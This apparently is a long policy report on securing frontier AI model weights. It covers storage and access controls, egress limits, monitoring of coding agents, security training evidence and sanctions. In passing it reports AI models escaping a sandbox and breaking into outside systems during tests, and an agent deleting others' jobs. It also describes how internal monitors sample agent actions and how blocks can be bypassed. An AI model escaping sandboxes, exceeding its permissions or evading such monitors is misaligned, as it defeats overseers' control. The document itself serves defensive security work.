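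Repeated requests often mean that the rule doesn't fit the work. For instance, the SL5 draft bans interactive coding, in which a researcher runs commands one at a time and sees each result, inside the enclaves that hold the weights. Interpretability researchers often work this way, but under the draft they would have to do so without direct access to the weights. Thiergart and colleagues allow less thoroughly reviewed code to run in confined environments elsewhere on the isolated network, to keep experiments fast. If researchers still asked for the same exception every week, the lab could build a tool that runs a limited set of approved measurements on the weights and returns only the results.

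## Building the rule into the tools

A tool that runs approved measurements on the weights lets researchers follow the rule without delaying their work. Small differences in effort matter because staff repeat the same few operations many times. Suppose loading a checkpoint through the approved system takes 20 minutes longer than copying it to a convenient machine, and a researcher does this ten times a week. Following the rule then takes more than three extra hours a week. If the lab cuts the difference to one minute, following the rule takes only ten extra minutes a week.

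The lab can also block unapproved ways of saving weights, for instance by setting its cloud accounts to refuse any attempt to save them outside the approved location. If the approved method stays slow, researchers will look for gaps in the block. But speeding up that method without blocking the others leaves them open to a thief.

### Defaults work better than advice

The best numbers on this come from outside AI labs. In May 2022 GitHub, which hosts software projects, said that about 16.5 per cent of its active users had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. It then began to require this of people who contribute code, and restricted the accounts of those who missed the deadline. In April 2024 it reported that nearly 95 per cent of the contributors who received the requirement in 2023 had enrolled, a rate that advice alone had never come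 close to achieving. The two figures cover different groups of users, so the difference between them somewhat overstates the effect of the requirement.

Google automatically switched the setting on for more than 150 million people. In February 2022 it reported that break-ins to those accounts had fallen by half.

Blocking a forbidden action is more dependable than making it slower. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt studied more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Chrome users dismissed 70 per cent of the warnings about a site's faulty security certificate. Firefox required more clicks to dismiss these warnings, and its users still dismissed 33 per cent. Akhawe and Felt doubted that the extra clicks alone explained the difference.

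AI researchers may behave differently from these users, because they have more to gain from getting around a control and are far more skilled at doing so.

### Storage, expiring access and a second approver

Central storage keeps every saved copy of the weights in a few monitored places. When it works well, researchers hardly notice it, because the training software saves checkpoints there by default and attempts to save them elsewhere fail. This prevents forgotten copies in private cloud folders. Central storage stops working as intended when the approved store is slow or full and staff start using temporary disks that nobody monitors. It also creates a risk that anyone who takes over one administrator's account may reach every model at once.

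Expiring access replaces permanent permission with a grant that ends on its own. In the example lab, only 20 of the 300 researchers need the raw weights. Permanent access for all 300 creates 50,400 account-hours a week in which a stolen login would open the weights, while weekly grants of ten hours for each of the 20 create 200. When a long job outlasts its grant and crashes overnight, managers start to issue very long grants, which defeats the control. Automated accounts are harder to limit because they train models and serve customers around the clock.

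Staff also ask for more access than they need when the broad permission is the easiest one to find. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes an internal service, AccessManager, that used GPT-4 to make narrower permissions easier to find. When an employee searched for a file store or system, the model suggested a role that would open it without granting broad access. People checked the suggestion, and several had to approve requests for sensitive resources.

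Two-party authorisation adds a delay while a colleague reads the request. At Anthropic, an employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at that moment, so one stolen account is not enough to reach them. The security key need not add to the delay. Juan Lang and colleagues at Google reported in *Security Keys* (2016) that employees signed in faster with such keys than with typed one-time codes.

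The two-party control fails if the two people collude or if the approver stops reading the requests. ASL-3 excludes "sophisticated" insiders from the threats it covers, and Anthropic defines these as people who have lasting access to the systems that process weights or who can request temporary access. Anthropic therefore does not claim that the control would stop the people entitled to use it.

### Approved software and encrypted memory

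Allowlisting stops a program from running until the company has approved it. Anthropic applies it to employees' devices and says it blocks less sophisticated malware. It is less effective in a research company because the work consists largely of writing new programs. An approved programming tool will run any script a researcher gives it, so a list that works well on laptops does little to control experiments on a cluster.

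For code repositories that hold weights or security systems, Anthropic requires extra reviews of some changes and a cryptographic signature on every change to show who made it. Its model Claude helps review routine changes so that engineers don't have to wait. This removes one reason to avoid review, although a model may miss its own mistakes in code it helped write.

Encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit between machines, but OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* points out that the weights must be decrypted before anyone can use them. Confidential computing is meant to protect them during use by keeping the processor's memory encrypted. A separate service releases the key only after verifying that the hardware is running approved software. Someone who controls the host machine, such as a cloud company's administrator, then can't simply read the weights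 from memory.

Debugging becomes slower for researchers because they can't freely inspect the memory either, and changed software may need new approval before it receives the key. The protection fails if the chip has a flaw or if the approved software itself can write out the weights. It also doesn't stop an employee who has permission to export them.

### How egress limits buy time

An egress limit slows theft because model weights are large. At one megabyte a second, a two-terabyte checkpoint takes about 23 days to copy. The last column of the table gives the share of the checkpoint a thief would have after an hour.

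| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy two terabytes | Copied after one hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte a second | 33 minutes | All of it |
| 100 megabytes a second | 5.6 hours | 18% |
| 10 megabytes a second | 2.3 days | 1.8% |
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | 0.18% |

An hour is a realistic response time. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying behaviour by a model. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. If a theft set off the same process, a thief copying at one gigabyte a second would finish about three minutes after the alert. If the thief copied at one megabyte a second, staff would have more than three weeks to stop the theft.

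The limit has to apply to the total data leaving the protected system. If 100 machines may each send one megabyte a second, a thief can copy out the checkpoint in 5.6 hours. A thief can also compress the checkpoint by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which usually loses some quality but cuts the file to a quarter of its size and the 23 days to about six. A limit only delays the theft, so it achieves little if nobody is watching the traffic.

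Some legitimate work needs to move just as much data, such as copying checkpoints to a second data centre or sending new models to the cloud companies that will run them for customers. This work can't wait 23 days, so a lab needs fast, approved connections between known sites, and each connection is an attractive target. Servers that answer customers are also hard to limit, because a popular service could send more than one megabyte a second, which is roughly 250,000 tokens at about four bytes per token. RAND noted in 2024 that the need to keep models available online limits how far a commercial lab can isolate them.

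A lab has to find out what data leaves its systems, and why, before it can set a limit. Anthropic says this work improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. In May 2025 it expected to lower its limits until stealing weights unnoticed became very difficult. It has not published the rate, so outsiders can't do this calculation for the real system.

Network limits also don't stop someone from carrying data out on a drive. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) lists Harold Martin, an IT specialist for a US defence contractor, among past insider cases. Prosecutors estimated that he had taken about 50 terabytes of digital material, as much data as 25 of these checkpoints.

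### What the labs say they have installed

The companies themselves reported everything in the next table. Anthropic's entries come from its 2025 report on ASL-3, its later risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI's come from its posts of June 2024 and August 2026 and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union.

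| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Central storage | Cloud controls block staff and software from saving weights outside the company's perimeter | Private network links to the storage that holds research weights (2024) |
| Expiring access | Grants time out; fewer people and programs have permanent access | Grants for sensitive resources expire (2024); fewer permanent privileges (2026) |
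| Two-party authorisation | A second employee approves access to weights | Several people approve access to unreleased weights |
| Software limits | Only approved programs run on employees' devices | Stronger sandboxes for code that models write and for other untrusted code (2026) |
| Egress limits | Caps on transfer rates; clusters also block outgoing traffic by default (2026) | Outgoing traffic may reach only listed destinations (2024) |
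| Encryption in use | Not among its published controls | Lists encryption in storage and in transit only |

OpenAI's list of destinations restricts where data can go, and Anthropic's caps limit how fast it can leave. A lab needs both, because without a cap, a thief who gets data out through a permitted destination is limited only by the speed of the connection. OpenAI described its list two years before its models escaped from a sandbox in the Hugging Face incident. The sandbox may have been separate from the supercomputers in that post, but the escape shows that a default block can be bypassed by breaking into a service it allows through. OpenAI says it has since designed its controls so that breaking into one such service is not enough to reach the internet.

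Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports full use of confidential computing. OpenAI proposed the related idea of trusted computing for AI processors in 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"*. In February 2026 Anthropic listed a study of confidential computing across all its model development as a possible project for its research on extreme security, but chose two others.

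The controls took a lot of staff time. Anthropic introduced more than 100 controls for ASL-3. In May 2025, 5.2 per cent of its employees worked in security and related roles, just above its minimum of 5 per cent. In April 2026 it began a company-wide effort that temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Each team had to meet fixed criteria, which Anthropic has not published, before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

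Google DeepMind's recommended security levels show how much protection the company thinks a model should have, but not which controls its researchers work under today.

### Friction inside the labs

Labs have published little about how often staff bypass these controls. When Anthropic announced that it had reached ASL-3, it listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its next tasks, but it did not say how many there were. Some of the controls therefore had known gaps from the start. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that exceptions are sometimes vital for research and that it paired them with compensating controls. Neither company has said how many copies of weights it has found outside approved storage, which would be the most direct measure of shadow storage.

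OpenAI has been more open about how security measures have hindered its research. After the July incident, it stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a limited, safer way to run code, then reviewed each type of work separately. By 18 August, a significant number of jobs for its new model, Astra, were still on hold. OpenAI says that the stricter standards brought "great cost and delays" to its frontier research. Restoring some access early was probably wise, because researchers with no approved way to work have the strongest reason to improvise. OpenAI also moved safety research to the new environments first, which kept it from being delayed the most.

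The best evidence on approval fatigue comes from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which can ask an employee to approve each command before it runs. In its report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic acknowledges that its staff are not very cautious when reviewing commands, probably because the overwhelming majority of reviews turn up nothing malicious. Most users have the system approve code changes and simple commands automatically.

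Approvers may take more care with requests to open weights, which are rarer and more obviously serious. But nearly all of these requests are honest too, and that is what leads approvers to stop paying attention. Besides limiting who may request the raw weights, a lab could let routine work run unattended inside a sealed environment and require a person's approval only to move anything out of it.

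### Software agents as insiders

Agents now write code, start jobs and read logs inside the labs, often using the permissions of the employee who launched them. Anthropic says that by April 2026 its use of agents had grown to a scale that traditional access control and monitoring weren't built for.

Insider-threat programmes weren't designed for AI agents either. Pistillo and colleagues, who advise the US government to treat AI models as insiders, describe an insider as someone with authorised access whose actions do damage, intentionally or not. An AI model can meet both conditions. But most of the official American definitions they reviewed refer to "a person" or to personnel, so the programmes may not cover models. A lab whose policy mentions only employees and contractors has the same gap. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that a model's misbehaviour in artificial tests doesn't prove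 it would misbehave in real use.

Most of what makes employees follow security rules has no clear equivalent for an AI agent. What an agent learns in a security course doesn't carry over to its next session unless someone adds it to the agent's instructions or training. An agent has no salary or career to lose, so dismissal is a weak threat. The developer can retrain or withdraw a faulty model, but that may take weeks and affects everyone who uses it.

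Clear instructions help, but a model can ignore them, so permissions still have to block what the instructions forbid. After its models broke into outside systems during tests, Anthropic advised evaluators to tell a model that it should not access the internet, not that it has no access. The earlier wording was false, and may have led the models to doubt that the systems they reached were real.

Agents are easier than people to control in some ways. A lab can record everything an agent does, test the same model thousands of times before trusting it, and withdraw its access in seconds. To do this, the lab has to give each agent its own identity, with fewer permissions than the employee who started it. It also has to make the safe configuration the default. Anthropic is building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. A mistake of this kind let one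 of its agents delete other people's jobs.

Monitoring has to catch any misuse that the permissions allow. Anthropic described a system for Opus 4.6 in which a supervising model checked Claude Code's work. For more than nine in ten employees, it checked at least 10 per cent of the code edits and commands. It raised about 10,000 flags a week. Another model removed common false alarms and wrote summaries for a researcher, who also read about 20 full transcripts a week.

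In a pilot test, the supervising model caught 91 per cent of 187 staged attacks designed to be subtle. At that detection rate, checking one action in ten would catch about 9 per cent of isolated harmful actions. The real figure should be higher, because the supervisor also reads the earlier steps in each session it checks. Anthropic had not tested the model that filters out false alarms, so the success rate of the whole system is unknown. By August 2026, Anthropic had extended monitoring to most other internal uses of agents built on its frontier models.

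Much of this monitoring happens after the fact, which is too late for weights that can be copied out in 33 minutes. Anthropic has built a faster system for its own model tests. When a model tries to break out, a classifier blocks the command before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Labs without such a system have to rely on egress limits and expiring access to contain an agent until someone reads the log.

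Anthropic wants to have central records of all its critical development work by 1 January 2027, and to use AI to search them for signs of misconduct by people and models. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* calls this "eyes on everything". The records would make it much harder for an agent or an employee to copy weights unnoticed. But some employees may find such close monitoring oppressive, which would give them a reason to move their conversations and notes to places the company can't see.

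## Training, and how much it changes behaviour

Labs, like most companies, have to rely on staff training for behaviour that software can't control, such as not describing how a model was trained over dinner, or admitting to having saved a checkpoint on the wrong disk. How well staff training works depends on what labs expect it to achieve.

### Four jobs, four measurements

The simplest job of training is to tell people that a rule exists. A lab can check whether this worked by giving staff a surprise question a few weeks later, such as whether the storage rule covers a compressed copy of a checkpoint.

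Training can also build skills that a quiz won't measure. An engineer who can explain how to cut off a suspicious transfer may still need 20 minutes to find the right console, so the lab has to time engineers as they do it.

Changing people's judgement is harder, because staff have to notice that an ordinary-looking request is wrong, often while busy with something else. The fair way to test the training is to simulate an attack without warning and compare trained staff with an untrained group. The test should also include genuine requests, because otherwise someone who refuses everything would get a perfect score.

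Finally, training shows employees what their colleagues and managers expect, and these expectations are among the better predictors of whether employees follow security rules. The lab can check whether employees have understood them by tracking how often and how soon people report their own mistakes.

Many studies of security training measure knowledge, although the training aims to change behaviour. Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024) combined 69 studies in *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users*. They measured effects in standard deviations, where an effect of 1 means that the average trained person does better than about 84 per cent of untrained people. Training had an effect of 1.02 on knowledge, attitudes and other precursors of behaviour, and 0.36 on behaviour itself (95 per cent confidence interval −0.09 to 0.80).

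That interval includes both no effect and a large effect. Prümmer and colleagues write of a "clear inability" of current training to change behaviour, which is a stronger claim than their numbers support. According to the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog's *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs*, 33 of the studies measured behaviour, some through people's own reports. No training method did significantly better than the others.

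### What the phishing experiments found

The best evidence on judgement comes from studies of phishing, in which attackers send messages to trick people into clicking a malicious link or giving away a password. Companies can send harmless imitations, called lures, to thousands of employees and count how many fall for them.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reported an experiment on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. The centre randomly assigned the employees to five groups and sent each person one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. In four groups, people who clicked saw one of four kinds of training page, and in the fifth they saw only an error message.

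The trained groups' failure rate was on average 1.7 percentage points lower. After adjusting for the lure, the month and each person's earlier failures, the odds of failing were 9.5 per cent lower with training. The benefit is unlikely to be due to chance, but the choice of lure affected the failure rate far more. Fewer than 2 per cent of recipients fell for a fake notice about their Outlook password, while 31 per cent fell for one about vacation policy.

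Ho and colleagues found that more than half the training sessions ended within ten seconds and that staff completed only 24 per cent of them. Those who finished an interactive exercise had 19 per cent lower odds of failing a later test, though they may have been more careful to begin with. People who finished a static page showed no such benefit, which suggests that the exercise itself did some good.

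Employees also had to take a general security course every year. How recently they had taken it made no significant difference to their failure rate, so the course doesn't seem to give protection that wears off over the year. It might still have a small lasting effect, which this analysis couldn't detect because it had no group that had never taken the course.

An earlier experiment found that training could do harm. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) studied 14,733 employees of a large company, who each received eight simulated phishing emails over 15 months. The company sent a randomly chosen half to a voluntary training page whenever they fell for one. That half clicked more often than the other half (3,593 times against 3,087) and more often took dangerous actions such as entering a password (2,730 times against 2,155).

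False reassurance may be the reason. Of the questionnaire respondents who remembered the page, 43 per cent said it had made them feel safe. But only 151 people completed the questionnaire, so this explanation is tentative. A short warning above the email did much better than the training page, cutting clicks from 3,964 to 1,427. However, the company put these warnings only on its test phishing emails, so some staff may have learned that a warning meant a test.

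Security training can fail even when employees cannot skip it. In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) tested compulsory training in a study of 12,511 employees at a US financial technology firm. Some had to watch lectures and pass a quiz, others also did interactive exercises, and the rest received no training. Each person then received one phishing lure within three months. Among trained employees, 10.5 per cent clicked, compared with 9.8 per cent of those without training.

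The title is slightly too strong. Regulations required the firm to train almost everyone, so the control group had only 462 people and the margin of error was nearly three percentage points either way. The study could easily have missed a benefit as small as the one in San Diego, though probably not a large one.

### Reminders, and the people who keep clicking

Training that works may work mainly as a reminder. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) sent three simulated phishing emails over six weeks to 4,554 employees of a company in Switzerland. Some of those who failed saw a training page. Others got an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that another failure would mean compulsory training. Those in the control group who failed were not told.

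Of the 127 people in the control group who fell for at least one lure, ten fell for all three. One of 151 did so after seeing the training page, and two of 136 after the warning email. These are small numbers over a short period, but the email worked about as well as the training page even though it contained no lesson. Employees rarely read the page, and the most susceptible told interviewers that it contained nothing new or useful. Offering a box of chocolates for reporting a lure made no difference.

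Tóth's *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), which followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 organisations for a year, reports the largest and longest-lasting improvement. The rate of successful attacks halved within six months. Help Net Security's *What keeps phishing training from fading over time* (2025) adds that the rate then levelled off, and that anyone who took an unsafe action had to complete a short training session before returning to work. Frequent, compulsory and immediate sessions may well work better than an annual course. But easier lures can also make the rate fall over time, and in the San Diego study the lures differed in difficulty by a factor of 17.

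Some people are more likely than others to click on phishing emails. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns that a US university ran on 19,341 staff between 2016 and 2020. People who clicked on one simulated email clicked on the next 20 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for people who hadn't clicked. Most of that gap reflected lasting differences between people, such as their jobs or technical knowledge. Clicking and then receiving the lesson that followed raised the chance of clicking on the next email by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points.

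Training pages that appealed to emotion or explicitly asked people to report suspicious emails largely removed this effect. The university hadn't assigned the pages at random, so the result needs to be tested in a randomized trial. For people who keep clicking, a lab would do better to provide stronger technical protection than to repeat the course.

### Fifty people with access, or five

Suppose 50 people at a lab have access to a set of weights, an attacker sends each of them a lure, and each has a 10 per cent chance of falling for it. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one falls for it is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5 per cent.

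| Invented example | 50 people with access | 5 people with access |
|---|---|---|
| No training (10% fall for the lure) | 99.5% | 41% |
| Training as effective as in San Diego (8.3%) | 98.7% | 35% |
| Training that halves the rate (5%) | 92.3% | 23% |

Training 50 people as effectively as San Diego did lowers the attacker's chance of success by less than one percentage point, and even halving the rate leaves the attacker very likely to succeed. Training would have to cut the rate from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent to help as much as reducing the group to five people. A lab should therefore limit access first. Training is more useful after that, because with five people it lowers the attacker's chance by about six percentage points.

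The calculation leaves out other safeguards, such as a physical security key and a second person's approval, which can stop an attacker from getting the weights after someone clicks. People in the same job also tend to fall for the same tricks, so the chance that nobody falls for a lure is higher than it would be if their responses were independent.

Limits on access also don't make people report attacks, whereas a large staff makes a prompt report more likely. In the 15-month experiment, about a tenth of the reports arrived within five minutes of the lure and 30 to 40 per cent within half an hour, and employees showed no sign of tiring of reporting. Lain and colleagues estimate that if an attacker targeted 100 people in a similar company, at least one would very probably report the attack within five minutes. At the financial technology firm, 17 lures drew both clicks and reports, and for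 nine of them the first report came before the first click.

Training may not lead more people to report phishing emails. Rozema and Davis found that it had no significant effect on how many people did. In the 15-month experiment, employees could report emails with a button in their email program, and those told they had correctly spotted a phishing email were more likely to report again. Part of that difference may be because people who are better at spotting phishing emails get more praise. Still, a lab can easily provide a reporting button and feedback to all staff, including the many who have no access to weights but may receive the same phishing emails.

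Training also has to cover the risks that access limits don't remove. The five people who keep their access still need good judgement, and so does everyone who knows the lab's algorithmic insights.

### What university laboratories learned about supervisors

University science offers more evidence about how a research group passes on its habits than phishing tests do, because those measure what one person does alone with an email. In 2012 the journal *Nature*, a University of California safety centre and the software company BioRAFT surveyed about 2,400 scientists. UCLA had set up the centre after a research assistant died from burns in a laboratory fire. *Nature* reported in January 2013 that 86 per cent of the scientists thought their laboratories were safe, yet nearly half had been injured at work. Only about 60 per cent had received training on the specific hazards they handled. More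 than a quarter of the junior researchers had been injured without reporting it to their supervisor.

The scientists chose whether to answer the survey, so the percentages may not hold for laboratories in general. But it shows how a group can feel safe because its members don't hear about one another's accidents. An AI lab would be even more prone to this, because copying a file to the wrong place doesn't immediately hurt anyone.

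Reviews of university safety have found little solid evidence on what works. In *A Review and Critique of Academic Lab Safety Research* (2020), Dana Ménard and John Trant found that universities lacked good data on accidents and that few studies had tested ways to prevent them. The US National Research Council's *Safe Science* (2014) recommended that professors set an example, that groups discuss safety regularly, and that people be able to report near misses without fear of punishment. These recommendations rest more on expert judgement and industry experience than on trials in universities.

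A 2010 explosion at Texas Tech University shows how a professor's safety rule can fail to reach students. The professors had set a limit of 100 milligrams for making certain explosive compounds. Two graduate students made about 10 grams, and one of them lost three fingers when it exploded. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the limit had been passed on by word of mouth and that the university had no formal way to check whether students knew about it. New researchers at an AI lab also learn much of their job from nearby colleagues, including where to keep model checkpoints.

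Supervisors can change their group's behaviour without sending anyone on a course. For *Modifying Supervisory Practices to Improve Subunit Safety* (2002), Dov Zohar repeatedly asked workers at a maintenance centre what their supervisors had talked to them about. He then told each supervisor how often safety had come up, and gave senior managers the same information. Minor injuries fell and more workers wore earplugs, while neither measure changed in a control group. A lab could do something similar by asking researchers each month what their team lead did the last time a security rule conflicted with a deadline.

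The evidence for hands-on practice is good but mixed. In *Relative Effectiveness of Worker Safety and Health Training Methods* (2006), Michael Burke and colleagues combined 95 studies of workplace safety training and found that methods that made people practise and respond to feedback led to greater gains in knowledge and fewer accidents than lectures did. Lynda Robson and colleagues limited their 2012 review to randomised trials and found 22. They concluded that training changes what workers do, but found too little evidence to conclude that it reduces injuries or that more engaging sessions work better. Drills are still the sensible choice for emergencies, since a lab can't otherwise find out whether its engineers can stop a transfer in time.

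### A programme by role

The programme below is a proposal based on this evidence, and nobody has tested it in an AI lab. People in each role practise the few decisions they face, because a single course for everyone would mostly cover other people's work.

| Role | Drill | Outcome to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Store an awkward checkpoint, such as a compressed or half-trained copy; start an AI agent with only the permissions it needs | Stray copies and over-broad permissions found three months later; time from a mistake to its report |
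| Infrastructure engineer | Stop a dummy checkpoint that is leaving the network at night, and keep the logs | Data lost before the transfer stopped; whether the logs survived |
| Contractor | Find a working access key, or receive a request for data from someone posing as lab staff | Share who report it directly to the lab, and how fast |
| Executive | Refuse an urgent call, in a colleague's cloned voice, to waive an access rule on launch day | Whether the executive checked the request and followed the exception procedure |

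Researchers should do their drill with their team lead taking part, so that they see the lead follow the rule. Each new grant of access can come with a one-line reminder of when the grant ends and where copies may go. Researchers would see the reminder when they need it, and would probably spend at least as much time on it as San Diego's staff spent on the training pages.

The engineers' drill matters most where data can move quickly. If a thief is copying a two-terabyte checkpoint at 100 megabytes a second, cutting the team's response time from an hour to 15 minutes would reduce the share stolen from 18 per cent to under 5 per cent. The lab should sometimes run the drill when the usual expert is on holiday.

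Contractors are easy to overlook because another company employs them. The contractors who obtained a key to Anthropic's Mythos Preview could use it for about two weeks, and a colleague who knew whom to tell might have ended their access sooner. Tóth also found that awareness fluctuated as staff came and went, so contractors need their drill in the first week rather than at the next annual session.

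Executives probably need the least formal training, but everyone else learns from what they do. If a chief executive gets a waiver from a security rule by phone on launch day, the staff who arranged it learn that the rule can be set aside when it is inconvenient.

The effect of training is harder to measure in a lab than in a hospital. To detect a fall in clicks from 10 to 8.3 per cent with a single phishing lure, a lab would need about 4,500 people in each of two groups, at the usual statistical standards. Few labs have that many employees, and none should give that many people access to weights. With a small group, it is better to test each person until they can do the task. With larger groups, the lab can train teams at different times and compare those who have finished with those still waiting. It should use lures of similar difficulty each time, or the security team could show progress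 just by sending easier ones.

The lab also has to tell employees the results of a drill and keep those results out of their performance reviews. Employees who expect trouble for failing a test may hide a real mistake.

### What the labs disclose

Labs have published very little about the security training they give staff. Anthropic is certified to ISO 27001, an international security standard that calls for awareness programmes, so it presumably trains its staff. But the certificate doesn't show whether the training works, and Anthropic's August 2026 report doesn't include training among its ten controls for securing model weights.

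OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, in December 2023, called for safety drills at least once a year so that staff would build "muscle memory" for emergencies. In version 2.2 of its policy, in 2025, Anthropic promised exercises for several kinds of incident, including a security incident involving model weights. Neither company appears to have published how fast its staff responded in drills or what they got wrong. OpenAI could, for example, test and report whether staff meet its 30-minute target for dealing with serious alerts.

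Each company moved engineers to security work in 2026. This may have been the most substantial hands-on training at either company, although it wasn't called training. OpenAI's engineers reproduced and fixed reported flaws, which is the kind of practice with feedback that Burke and colleagues favoured. If the engineers took these habits back to their old teams, the effect could last longer than that of any course. The companies could check by comparing the security flaws in code that these engineers wrote before and after the move.

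## Sanctions on individuals

Training helps employees who want to follow a rule, but a lab also has to decide what to do about those who knowingly break it, for example to save time or to sell a secret. Deterrence theory, which goes back to the eighteenth-century jurist Cesare Beccaria, holds that punishment prevents more offences when it is more certain, more severe and quicker.

### When a penalty outweighs the gain

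The economist Gary Becker turned this idea into arithmetic in 1968. In a simple version, g is what a person gains by breaking a rule, p is the probability that someone detects the breach and punishes it, and F is what the penalty costs that person. Someone who weighs nothing else will obey if

p × F > g

so the penalty has to exceed g/p. The last column of the table applies this to an invented shortcut, copying a checkpoint to a faster machine, that is worth $100 to a researcher.

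| Chance of detection and punishment | Penalty must exceed | For a $100 shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 times the gain | $10,000 |
| 10% | 10 times the gain | $1,000 |
| 50% | Twice the gain | $200 |

A penalty equivalent to $200 might be an awkward conversation and a day without access. Most colleagues would think a $10,000 penalty unjust for a shortcut that did no visible harm, and a manager would probably find a reason not to impose it. The harsher penalty could therefore deter less, because the probability of punishment, p, depends partly on whether someone who finds a breach acts on it.

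The limits of severe penalties are even clearer for theft. If a thief expects to make $5 million from a set of weights and has a 1 per cent chance of being caught, the penalty will deter him only if he considers it as bad as losing more than $500 million. No employer or court can impose such a penalty. If the chance of being caught is 50 per cent, the figure falls to $10 million, and a long prison term and a ruined career might come close to that.

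Logging often deters theft more than a harsher penalty would, because an employer can do little more than dismiss someone and sue, whereas good logs can raise the chance of detection many times over. Logs also help the lab respond to a breach sooner, help clear innocent people, and may let the lab stop a transfer before the thief gains anything. But they deter only if staff know about them and someone reads them.

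Penalties deter more when they come quickly, because people discount the future. If an employee gives a penalty four years away half the weight of an immediate one, the expected penalty (p × F) has to be twice as large to have the same effect. Labs are also more likely to catch people who break rules repeatedly. Someone who breaks a rule every week, with a 1 per cent chance of detection each time, has a 41 per cent chance of being caught within a year. This helps less against theft, because a thief may need to succeed only once.

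The formula doesn't cover accidents, since people don't weigh the consequences of a mistake before making it. It also works poorly against spies whose governments will shelter them afterwards.

### What surveys and field studies found

*A Meta-Analysis of Deterrence Theory in Information Security Policy Compliance Research* (Simon Trang and Benedikt Brendel, 2019) combined earlier studies of sanctions and workplace security and found that sanctions were associated with less rule-breaking overall. The link was stronger for malicious acts, and in cultures where people accept large differences in power or dislike uncertainty. These findings suggest that the threat of punishment would deter theft in a lab more than the well-meant shortcuts that make up most breaches. It may also be less effective in an informal Californian company than in a more hierarchical one.

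Individual studies disagree about how well the severity and certainty of punishment predict employees' intentions to follow security rules. John D'Arcy, Anat Hovav and Dennis Galletta surveyed 269 employees of eight companies in 2009 and found that severity was the better predictor. In the same year, Tejaswini Herath and Raghav Rao surveyed 312 employees of 77 organisations and found that people who thought detection likely were more inclined to comply, while those who expected severe penalties were less inclined to. Siponen and Vance found that sanctions no longer predicted intentions once they took employees' excuses into account.

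Most of these studies measure stated intentions, which are an unreliable guide to behaviour. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran compared the two in 2006 using 47 experiments, many of them about health. Programmes that shifted people's intentions by 0.66 standard deviations shifted their behaviour by only 0.36. If security is similar, sanctions that have a moderate effect on intentions in a survey may have only a small effect on behaviour.

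Most studies that observed behaviour looked at other kinds of work. Daniel Nagin and colleagues ran an experiment in the call centres of a fundraising company, whose staff could earn bonuses by claiming pledges that nobody had made. The company varied how many of the false claims it appeared to catch. Many employees cheated more when it seemed to catch fewer, as Becker's model predicts, but a substantial group did not respond. Employees' feelings about how the company treated them explained part of the difference.

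Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee studied 392 US restaurants that installed software for spotting theft by staff. Recorded theft fell by about a fifth, mostly because existing staff changed their behaviour rather than because thieves left. The restaurants chose when to install the software, so the evidence is weaker than an experiment's, but the result is consistent with the case for logging. The nearest test in office security is the Swiss phishing study by Lain and colleagues, in which a mild warning email, sent quickly and after nearly every failure, reduced repeat failures.

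### Prosecution at UCLA, shutdown at Los Alamos

Two American research institutions show what severe sanctions can do when they arrive late or reach the wrong people.

In December 2008, Sheharbano Sangji, a 23-year-old research assistant at UCLA, was drawing up a chemical that ignites in air when her syringe came apart. She wasn't wearing a protective coat, and she died of her burns 18 days later. Two months before the fire, university inspectors had noted that people in the laboratory worked without coats, but nobody had made sure that they began wearing them.

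California's workplace safety agency fined the university $31,875 in 2009. In December 2011, nearly three years after the fire, prosecutors brought felony charges against the university's governing board and Patrick Harran, the professor who ran the laboratory. Many accounts describe the case as the first criminal prosecution of an American academic over a laboratory accident. Prosecutors dropped the charges against the board in 2012 after it accepted responsibility for conditions in the laboratory, promised safety reforms and endowed a $500,000 scholarship. Harran avoided trial in 2014 by agreeing to do 800 hours of community service and pay $10,000 to a burn centre, without admitting guilt.

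The case probably got professors' attention because the defendant set the laboratory's habits and was not a junior colleague. But UCLA had begun to tighten its training and inspections in 2009, so it is hard to say how much the prosecution added. A much smaller penalty from the inspectors in October 2008, such as closing the laboratory until everyone had a coat, might have achieved more. An AI lab could likewise suspend a team's access to weights when the team's lead leaves a known breach uncorrected.

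Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, acted quickly but on bad information. In July 2004 it could not account for two classified computer disks, and the same month a laser injured a student's eye. The director, Peter Nanos, halted almost all work and complained publicly of "cowboys" who ignored the rules. The laboratory suspended about two dozen people and dismissed several. Some sensitive work did not fully resume until early 2005.

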